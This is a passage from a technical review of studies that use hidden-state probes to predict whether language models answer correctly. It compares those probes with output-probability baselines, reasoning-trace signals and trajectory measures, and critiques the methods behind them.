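This result is good evidence that the probe does more than follow the model's most common answer. It is weaker evidence about how the probe compares with the output probabilities, because the other methods tested were greedy decoding, random choice and majority vote. Majority vote must fail on a group selected for having a wrong majority. Choosing the answer with the highest P(True), or the highest logit score at the exact answer, would have been a more informative comparison.

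### Errors that look like knowledge

"Inside-Out" confirmed the central claim under a stricter definition, with P(True) as a strong baseline. Other results limit the claim. Orgad and colleagues found that their own probes rarely beat the logits on tasks the probes weren't trained on. They also found that, on trivia, probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 when identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 when identifying questions on which it kept repeating one mistake.

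Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer the explanation that a model can produce some errors by much the same process that yields correct facts about the same subject. If "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in its training text, for example, the model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". To find such errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as *associated* with the subject if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and otherwise as *unassociated*, or closer to a blind guess.

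The same answers were then scored with a probe on the last layer's state at the final token and with the probability of the answer token. For Llama 3 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated errors, while the probability had 0.86 and 0.49. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the probe and 0.89 and 0.46 for the probability.

The probe added most where the probability was useless, but even there it was a poor detector. This is partly because the associated group consists of the errors that, like correct answers, depend on the subject. A fairer comparison would again train an output classifier, since the probe was trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers.

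Another test of the claim is whether the signal is specific to the model that gives the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states on the question or those of another model reading the same question. The baseline was therefore the other model's hidden states, not the logits. Over full test sets, the model's own states had little or no advantage. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with agreement of about 80% on factual questions and 75% on mathematical ones.

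On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's states for facts, and none for mathematics. This is evidence for a modest amount of private information about factual recall. But on these questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any signal in the second model's states about its own success pushes its probe toward the wrong prediction about the first. This makes the size of the advantage harder to interpret than its presence. Like P(IK), these probes also use only the question, so they can't rank different answers to it.

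### A misplaced threshold

The strongest challenge to the idea of hidden knowledge comes from a task with a one-word answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single edit. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time and so scored 50%. A probe on a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in its training data.

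The logits also contained much of this seemingly hidden knowledge. Without any training, the gap between the logits for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all conclusions, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Replacing zero with a single threshold fitted on other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC was still 0.076 higher than the logit gap's. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.008, with the probe at 0.989 and the logit gap at 0.980.

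For this kind of task, most of what a model appears to know but doesn't express is captured by a single number computed from its logits. This isn't true of every task. In a second task, where the model had to check where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid, the 0.6B model's logit gap reached 0.587 and the probe reached 0.704.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap in "Inside-Out", because shifting every log-odds of "True" by a constant leaves $K$ unchanged. It matters more in studies that compare a probe with what the model actually answers. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the logit gap, both raw and corrected for the model's bias towards one answer. They also recommend checking the visible text. When they had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten surface features such as length and format matched or beat the probes. Similarly, *Operational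 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe chose a correct answer on 34 of 39 questions, and a selector using only surface features did so on 35.

### The right value behind a wrong answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking result from trials on which the model was wrong. Each prompt assigns one value to a first key, such as "apple", and another to a second key, such as "banana". After several hundred tokens of filler, in which "banana" keeps recurring, the model has to give the first key's value. With 256 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5 3B was right on 20% of trials. On most of the others, it gave another of the roughly 50 candidate values.

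A linear probe trained on half of the trials predicted the correct value from the final-layer hidden state with an accuracy of 0.739 on held-out trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. Chance was about 0.02, and a probe on the middle layer reached only 0.083. The final-layer result came from the most favourable of four settings. With twice the filler, accuracy fell to 0.390. In the other two settings, which give one key several values and ask for the earliest, it was 0.354 and 0.124.

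It may seem odd that a state from which the model computes a wrong answer should contain the right one. But the model outputs only the token with the highest logit. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe the choice by a selection margin,

$$M = z_{\text{correct}} - \max_{v \neq \text{correct}} z_v,$$

and the model picks another token whenever $M$ is negative. The correct value can still be present in the rest of the logits. Suppose "banana" has a logit of 9, "apple" 7 and "cherry" 4, while the capitalised forms "Apple", "Banana" and "Cherry" have 3, 1 and 1. The model outputs "banana". A linear probe that has learned to rely on the capitalised forms outputs "apple".

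These numbers are invented, but the algebra guarantees something like them. Under the rank condition, any linear probe on the normalised last state has an exact equivalent on the full logits. If Karim and colleagues' probe used that state, the value it recovered could also be recovered from the logits, even though taking the highest logit did not select it. The result would then show that the top token is a poor summary of the logits, which is a weaker claim than that the logits lack the answer.

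The state that Karim and colleagues call final may come from just before the last layer, because they number the embedding 0 and the final state 35, and the model has 36 layers. Ruscio and Thompson describe a check that would settle this, which is to multiply the saved state by the output matrix and compare the result with the model's own logits. The check exposed an error in an earlier version of their work, which had normalised the final state twice. The faulty states reproduced the model's top token in 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction.

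Chance is also too weak a baseline here. The prompt assigns only two values, and the filler repeats the wrong one, so the correct value may often have ranked second among the candidates. A fairer comparison would count how often this happened and train another probe on the full logits with the same labels.

For facts that a model must recall from training, the share of recoverable answers seems much smaller. Ruscio and Thompson studied eight models' failures on questions about topics such as people and books. A probe trained on the middle layers ranked the first token of the correct answer above those of other answers of the same type in 27% to 31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%.

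### Programs from diffusion models

Results for probes are less favourable on code. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They averaged each program's hidden states over all its tokens. To get the probe direction, they subtracted the mean for programs that failed their tests from the mean for programs that passed. They compared only attempts at the same problem.

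All six diffusion models contained a correctness signal. The signal did not come only from style, because the probe on DiffuCoder 7B could still separate working programs from copies with a small change in meaning, such as "<" replaced by "<=" (AUROC 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another).

The probe had no consistent advantage over token confidence. On DiffuCoder's own programs, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.842, and average token entropy (with low entropy counting as confident) scored 0.838. A second confidence score, the log-probability of the program's tokens with the program masked, scored 0.798. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the program scored 0.703.

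The entropy baseline was stronger than usual because a diffusion model's attention runs in both directions, so the entropy at each position of a finished program can depend on everything before and after it. Usually only the probe can use the completed answer, but here both scores could. The probe still had two other advantages, because it learned from labels and Miglani and colleagues picked its best layer using the same scores that they reported. It did not outperform entropy even with these advantages, which is evidence against hidden states being the better signal of correctness.

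The DiffuCoder comparison, though, used only 95 programs for 19 problems, too few to treat a difference of 0.004 as meaningful. Averaging the hidden state over every token may also weaken the signal, since the choice of token mattered so much in Orgad and colleagues' results. A better test would use more problems, choose the layer using a separate set of problems, and try reading the hidden state at the lines where passing and failing programs differ.

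Miglani and colleagues then tried to improve the code by adding the probe direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states as it wrote. Without intervention, 43.3% of its programs passed. Adding random directions of the same size left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 42.9%. Pushing the hidden states towards "pass" lowered the rate to 38.8%, and pushing them towards "fail" lowered it to 29.8%.

A follow-up on 30 tasks gave similar results. The unmodified model solved 15 tasks. It solved 14 when pushed towards "pass" and 5 when pushed towards "fail". Limiting the push towards "pass" to positions that were still masked brought the count back to 15. The model solved only 5 with a separate direction trained to make known correct solutions more probable. One suggested reason is that broken programs need different repairs. For example, one needs a new boundary condition and another needs a missing update.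 A direction averaged over many failures can separate good programs from bad ones without containing the change that any particular program needs.

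## How the signal changes along a reasoning trace

Most of those comparisons used probes on hidden states from after the model had finished its answer. Researchers have also trained probes on states at the end of the question and at many points during the reasoning. A state at the end of the question can hold information about the question's difficulty and the model's familiarity with the subject, but only later states can hold information about the particular solution the model is writing.

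### Before the first token

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the state at the last token of each trivia question. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, giving $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and did the same for the failures, giving $\mu_{\text{false}}$. A new question's score is its position along the line between the two averages, measured from their midpoint $\mu$:

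$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of six models, this score had an AUROC of 0.826 on new trivia questions. Without retraining, it reached 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.770 on questions about Olympic medals. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, it was at chance (0.499), and no model exceeded 0.601. AUROCs for simple sums such as "5 plus 2" ranged from 0.782 to 0.858, so numbers themselves were not the obstacle.

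The two baselines were the confidence that the model stated in words and a classifier trained on OpenAI's text embeddings of the questions. Neither used the logits. The embedding classifier beat the probe on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but usually did worse on other subjects. So on familiar material the wording of the question was at least as informative as the hidden state, while the probe's advantage elsewhere suggests that it relied on information less tied to the training questions.

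The failure of trivia-trained probes to transfer to GSM8K doesn't show that the hidden states lack a correctness signal for mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes directly on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a small specialised mathematics model, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.84 over three datasets. A classifier on word frequencies reached 0.64, and question length reached 0.61. This paper, too, had no logit baseline.

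Predicting whether the model will answer correctly gets harder when it reasons for longer. Between the lowest and highest of the three reasoning-effort settings in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, perhaps because the outcome depends more on text that the model has yet to write. Still, a nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the signal may have remained in a form that a linear probe can't use.

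Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested probes on contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap is noise, because the researchers estimated some success rates from just five attempts. But the gap still suggests that much of what a probe detects before generation is the ordinary difficulty of the question.

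Code gives the highest scores. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3 4B on 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, of which it solved 40% at the first attempt. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone had 0.657, so Di Cicco removed its linear effect. For each entry $h_j$ of the state, this means fitting a straight line to the number of prompt tokens $n$ and keeping the remainder,

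$$h_j' = h_j - (a_j + b_j n).$$

A probe trained on the remainders reached 0.842, so length explains little of the score. Difficulty could still explain more of it, because length is a weak stand-in for difficulty and the tasks ranged from easy to hard. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-frequency classifier reached 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, and the probe reached 0.91. They used a different label (success in any of five attempts), but the result suggests much of Di Cicco's signal could come from the task description.

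### From the first step to the last

If the early signal is mostly about the question, it should grow once the model begins to work on a solution. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for every tenth of the trace. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%, and compared the probes with BERT, an older text classifier, which they trained on the question and the trace so far. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of mathematics problems.

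| Model and dataset | Probe, 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | Text, 0% | Text, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B, AQuA | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
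| Mistral 7B, Olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

In four of the six rows, the probe scores less than five points higher with the whole trace than with the question alone. The exception is AQuA, a multiple-choice dataset. The probe's score for Mistral on AQuA jumps by almost 13 points in the last tenth of the trace, but the text baseline also does much better at the end than at the start. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's failed solutions often end with a remark that none of the options fits, which any reader could use to predict failure. They also chose each probe's layer by its accuracy before generation, apparently on the test questions. This favours the first column and may make the curves look flatter than they are.

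Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found both flat and rising patterns within the Qwen2.5 family. In the 3B model, the average probe scores of correct and incorrect traces differed most at the first step, by 0.41. In the 7B model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38. The AUROC for the 3B model was 0.787 at the first step and 0.754 at the last, but the difference means little with 89 traces.

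A classifier on the words of the first step reached only 0.590, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that the model conceals an error it has detected. But the hidden state at that step also depends on the question, which the classifier didn't see, so question difficulty could explain much of the gap between the classifier and the hidden-state probe. At the end of the trace, a probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.676 for the log-probability of the whole trace and 0.721 for P(True). Neither of these output-probability baselines was trained on labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier trained on the probabilities would do.

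*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* separates question difficulty from answer correctness in the early signal. When the baseline already includes question difficulty, early hidden states add little to predictions of correctness across questions. They can still distinguish a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, which no score read before generation can do.

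### Intermediate answers

A reasoning trace with several candidate answers offers many chances to test a probe. Zhang and colleagues used six such models. Five were Llama and Qwen models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. After cutting the traces into chunks at words such as "wait", they merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input $e_i$ was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of chunk $i$, and its output was

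$$p_i = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\bigr),$$

or simply a logistic regression when the search over designs favoured no intermediate layer. Most intermediate answers in mathematics were correct, so the loss gave correct answers a different weight:

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[w\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Here $w$ is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of correct ones, and $\alpha$ is a tuned factor.

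For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC on new questions was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.80 on AIME (a harder contest) and 0.67 on KnowLogic (logic puzzles). Larger models tended to score higher. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 0.9 on AIME, though with only 104 answers from 25 problems. The expected calibration errors were mostly low:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
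|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Low calibration error doesn't mean a probe can find mistakes. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 83%, but it achieved this by labelling nearly every answer as correct. A probe that gave every answer the same probability, equal to the share correct, would also be well calibrated.

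Zhang and colleagues ran neither a logit baseline nor a text baseline. The probe takes the last layer's state as input, so a linear version of it may have an exact equivalent on the full logits. The result is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contain information that the output probabilities lack. The text alone might also reveal whether the answer is correct, since a merged chunk can include the model's own check, such as a remark that the result fits the equation.

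Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes short solutions. This probe did much worse on MATH than the probe for the reasoning model built on the same base. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens a model's ability to verify its own answers. A simpler possible explanation is the amount of training data. The reasoning model supplied 6,259 labelled chunks from 1,000 problems, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supplied one answer per problem, so its probe probably had far less data.

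Zhang and colleagues tested when the signal appears by training a probe on hidden states from earlier paragraphs in a chunk to predict whether the chunk's answer would be correct. For the 8B Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 74% at the 95% mark, and it peaked at 79% at the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. The late rise resembles the peak that Orgad and colleagues found at exact answer tokens.

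The precision and recall of the main probe on this dataset imply that about 70% of the test answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be about 70% accurate. The probe's accuracies of 65% and 69% in the first half of the chunk are no better than that. Training with the weighted loss catches more errors but lowers accuracy somewhat, so AUROC is the better measure. AUROC also rises closer to the answer.

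Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics datasets, MATH and GSM8K. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, compared with 0.82 for the probe trained on GSM8K itself. On the logic puzzles, the MATH probe fell to 0.63 and the GSM8K probe to 0.56. Transfer harmed calibration more than ranking. The probe trained on the puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME did (0.81 and 0.80), but its calibration error was 0.31.

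Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop reasoning early, ending each trace at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8B Llama model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at roughly the same number of tokens. This shows that the model often continues after reaching a correct answer that a probe can identify. A stopping rule based on token confidence might have saved as many tokens, but they didn't test one.

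### A decline that can come from the sample

In some studies, the signal seems to weaken as the trace gets longer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) gave 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH to Qwen3 8B and trained probes on the final layer's states after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens, up to 512. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed near 0.8 past the hundredth token and then declined.

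David attributes the decline to a change in the sample. Easy problems have short traces, so the traces that remain at later positions come mostly from hard problems. To see how this lowers a score, suppose the model solves 80 of 100 easy problems and 20 of 100 hard ones. The probe scores every easy trace above every hard one, and within each group it ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one 75% of the time.

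| Correct trace | Incorrect trace | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | hard | 64% | 100% |
| easy | easy | 16% | 75% |
| hard | hard | 16% | 75% |
| hard | easy | 4% | 0% |

At the start, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.88. By token 400, the easy traces have all ended and only pairs of hard traces remain, so the AUROC is 0.75. It falls even though the probe is no worse at judging any single trace.

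In David's data, accuracy within each difficulty group stayed nearly constant, as this account predicts. The account fits less well with the early AUROC on a fixed set of long traces, which was still above 0.84. If long traces were simply harder to rank, it should have been low from the start. The late AUROC on the same set would show whether some of the signal really fades.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the early AUROC of 0.84. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77, counting ties as half. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, both well above chance but below 0.84. David also limited the model to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished at the limit. These traces probably counted as wrong, in which case the probe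 was partly predicting length.

David's output baseline combined next-token entropy with the number of tokens so far and reached at most 0.59. But entropy at a single position summarizes a trace poorly. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) instead uses the level and trend of output uncertainty across the tokens written so far. On GSM8K, this profile reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 by the 300th token, and the score rose steadily as the profile covered more of the trace. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) moved a 64-token window along traces from three benchmarks and found that token confidence also separated correct from incorrect traces best near the end. The late rise therefore occurs in output probabilities as well as in hidden states.

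### Position as a confound

Hidden states also reflect how far the reasoning has got, which a probe can exploit. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. For three small reasoning models, the best probes were right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and their mistakes were usually close to the right part. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, longer than any in the training data, the accuracy of the middle-layer probes fell to between 13% and 25%. They warn that their probes may be picking up the token's position and the usual length of a trace rather than progress towards a solution. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) similarly reports that different reasoning steps occupy different regions of hidden-state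 space.

When a study measures position as a percentage of the trace, a probe can appear to detect correctness when it is partly detecting trace length. The 20% mark is token 100 in a trace of 500 tokens and token 1,000 in a trace of 5,000. If the hidden state reflects how many tokens came before it, a probe trained at the 20% mark can infer the length of the whole trace, which is unknown at that point in a live run. Long traces are wrong more often, so this information gives the probe an unfair advantage in predicting correctness.

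Reading a trace at a percentage of its length can hint at correctness, because the cutoff depends on how long the full response turns out to be. Reading every trace after the same number of tokens removes that hint. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used both kinds of cutoff to measure how the hidden state moves in models of three sizes. The AUROCs for the three models were 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 at 20% of the response, and 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 after 64 tokens. In that study at least, using percentages did not inflate the early signal by much.

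An answer's position can also help a probe when a study pools intermediate answers from all parts of a trace, as Zhang and colleagues did. A tenth attempt exists only if the model was still working after nine, which is more common on hard problems. A probe could therefore give late answers lower scores without any information about the answers themselves. A baseline that received only the attempt number would measure how much this helps.

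### Layers and positions together

The effect of position also depends on the layer. Before generation, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' scores were poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Afzal and colleagues found layers 14 and 16 among the best on all three datasets. Di Cicco compared only the last eight of 36 layers and found almost no difference between them. Yuan and colleagues report a peak at 70% to 85% of the depth, but the best layers they list range more widely, from layer 8 of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini to layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They picked each layer using 100 problems, so some of this variation is probably noise.

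Probes with other targets show a similar pattern. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) predicts the final answer from states along the trace and also gets its best results from layers between the middle and the end. On tool-calling tasks, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) finds the strongest probes in middle to late layers. Scores there are high before generation, dip at 5% to 10% of the trace and then recover. Afzal and colleagues' AQuA results also dip, by 8 to 10 points at the 10% mark. The dip may occur because the end of the prompt is the same point in every example, while the 10% mark can fall on any word.

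Zhang et al. and David both used only the last layer, so they may have missed a stronger signal in the middle layers. A probe on those layers also has no guaranteed equivalent on the logits.

The most complete measurements come from diffusion models. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) studied LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B over 128 steps. Each step is a round of filling in masked text rather than a step of reasoning. They trained probes for every layer at seven of these steps, in each of four regions of the output. For JSON data, the probes' AUROC was about 0.8 from the start and barely rose. It rose from about 0.7 to about 0.8 for GSM8K, and from about 0.75 to between 0.84 and 0.87 for code.

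In LLaDA, the best layers for most tasks were 22 to 28 of 33. In Dream, the best layers were mostly in the middle or somewhat above it. The exception was JSON, where they moved down to layers 4 to 7 from step 32 onwards. The region mattered little, since averaging all four regions into one changed the best score by less than 0.03.

Unlike most studies of traces, this one also trained a classifier on output probabilities, using the same labels as the hidden-state probe. The classifier's inputs were the average entropy and top probability at the positions still masked. The probe beat the best output score in all eight combinations of model and task, by 0.097 on average. The largest gap was on GSM8K with Dream, where the probe scored 0.818 and the trained classifier scored 0.639. Beating a trained classifier is better evidence of the hidden states' advantage than beating raw entropy, but this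 classifier ignored positions that the model had already filled in, which were nearly all of them by the late steps.

To find out what the earliest signal consists of, Chiu and Liu also gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and trained a probe on its last prompt token to predict whether the diffusion models would succeed. On GSM8K, this probe scored 0.69, compared with 0.71 for probes on each diffusion model's own states at the first step. Most of the starting signal was therefore prompt difficulty, which another model's states also reflect. Chiu and Liu probed the left-to-right model only at the end of the prompt, so they did not test whether it accumulates a correctness signal while generating, though they conclude that only diffusion models do. Zhang and colleagues' probes did improve as a left-to-right model approached its answer.

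## Movement of hidden states compared with output confidence

A probe usually reads the hidden state at one position. Researchers have also measured how hidden states move over a whole trace, including how far they travel and how direct the path is. These measures have often predicted correctness much better than token confidence, but the comparisons are rarely fair. The movement measures can use the whole trace and sometimes thousands of labels, while the confidence scores usually use no labels and may come from a single token.

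### Distance and direction over a trace

In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each block. At each layer $\ell$, a trace of $N$ blocks becomes a path through $N$ points, $\bar h_\ell^{(1)}, \dots, \bar h_\ell^{(N)}$. Let $u_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{(N)} - \bar h_\ell^{(1)}$ be the drift from the first point to the last, and let $v_\ell^{(n)} = \bar h_\ell^{(n)} - \bar h_\ell^{(n-1)}$ be the step into block $n$. The three measures average over the model's $L$ layers:

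$$\text{Net Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell} \frac{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \lVert v_\ell^{(n)} \rVert,$$

$$\text{Aligned Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \frac{v_\ell^{(n)} \cdot u_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell^{(n)} \rVert\,\lVert u_\ell \rVert}.$$

Net Change is the straight-line distance from start to finish, divided by the number of blocks. Cumulative Change is the total distance travelled. Aligned Change is the average cosine between each step and the overall drift, so it equals 1 for a straight path. Two paths in a plane show the difference:

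| Path | Net Change | Cumulative Change | Aligned Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0), (1.5, 2), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 5 | 1 |

Both paths have three points and drift by (3, 4), a distance of 5, so their Net Change is 5/3. The first path's steps have lengths 3 and 4, and their cosines with the drift are 0.6 and 0.8.

Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters each. The tasks were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and travelling-salesman problems, which require finding the shortest route through a graph. Each model generated five traces per question. The table gives the mean AUROC over models and tasks, with the sign of Cumulative Change reversed because hidden states travelled less in correct traces.

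| Score | Source | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Net Change | hidden states, whole trace | 0.71 |
| Cumulative Change | hidden states, whole trace | 0.74 |
| Aligned Change | hidden states, whole trace | 0.73 |
| Logit margin | output at one position | 0.59 |
| Entropy | output at one position | 0.44 |
| Perplexity | output at one position | 0.49 |

The researchers computed the output scores from the next-token probabilities after adding "Final Answer:" to the end of the finished trace. "Perplexity" here means one divided by the probability of the top token. By this point the model's answer is usually fixed, whether right or wrong. When the answer is a route, its first token may be only the starting point.

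The entropy figure is also misleading. High entropy means low confidence, so if entropy is informative, its AUROC should fall below 0.5 unless its sign is reversed. Vilas and colleagues apparently didn't reverse it, and doing so would give a mean of 0.56. Reversed entropy reaches 0.77 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA, compared with 0.74 for each of the hidden-state measures, but only 0.41 for the DeepSeek model on the route problems. Entropy at this one token is therefore sometimes useful but erratic.

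### How trace length enters the measures

Cumulative Change adds a term for every new block, so it grows with the length of the trace. Net Change has the number of blocks in its denominator, so it tends to shrink as the trace gets longer. Aligned Change can also depend on length, even though it is an average of cosines.

Suppose the hidden states move in random steps of length 1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to each other. If we treat them as exactly at right angles, the drift has length $\sqrt{N-1}$, and the cosine of each step with the drift is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$.

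| Trace | Blocks | Net Change | Cumulative Change | Aligned Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 10 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 20,000 tokens | 40 | 0.16 | 39 | 0.16 |

All three measures give the shorter trace a better score, although both traces wander in exactly the same way. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) reports this effect in real traces. Harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths, but the relationship reversed after a correction for length.

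The appendices of "Tracing the Traces" give no AUROC for length alone. The closest comparison is a rule that picks the shortest of five traces, which was 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average than a majority vote over all five. Vilas and colleagues conclude that length is an unreliable proxy for correctness. But the rule compares traces for the same question, while their AUROC pools traces from all questions, easy and hard. Length could therefore account for much of the AUROC and still be a poor way to choose between five attempts at one question.

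They also used the measures to save tokens. In one experiment, the model sampled up to five traces, one at a time, and stopped at the first whose score passed a threshold. If none passed, it took a majority vote. Compared with always voting over five traces, this used 48% fewer tokens on average (14% to about 70%, depending on the setting) and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. In a second experiment, a random forest used the measures after 2,000 tokens to choose which of five traces to continue. This saved 61% of tokens and raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

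The savings are real, but it is unclear how much the hidden states contribute. On AIME, the DeepSeek model with the Net Change rule stopped after 1.22 traces on average and scored 61.9%, compared with 56.7% for the vote. A rule that stops so early mostly returns the first trace, and Vilas and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a single trace. With only 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The thresholds also came from labelled answers to 30% of the questions, so the procedure needs some labels even though the measures don't.

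### Distance from past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, make labels part of the method. They record the hidden states of all layers at the marker that opens the reasoning and at the marker that closes it. The *activation delta* is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta = H_{\text{end}} - H_{\text{start}}.$$

Averaging the deltas of correct traces gives a success centroid, $V_{\text{succ}}$, and averaging those of incorrect traces gives a failure centroid, $V_{\text{fail}}$. The distance between two such sets of vectors $A$ and $B$ is the ordinary distance at each layer, averaged over layers:

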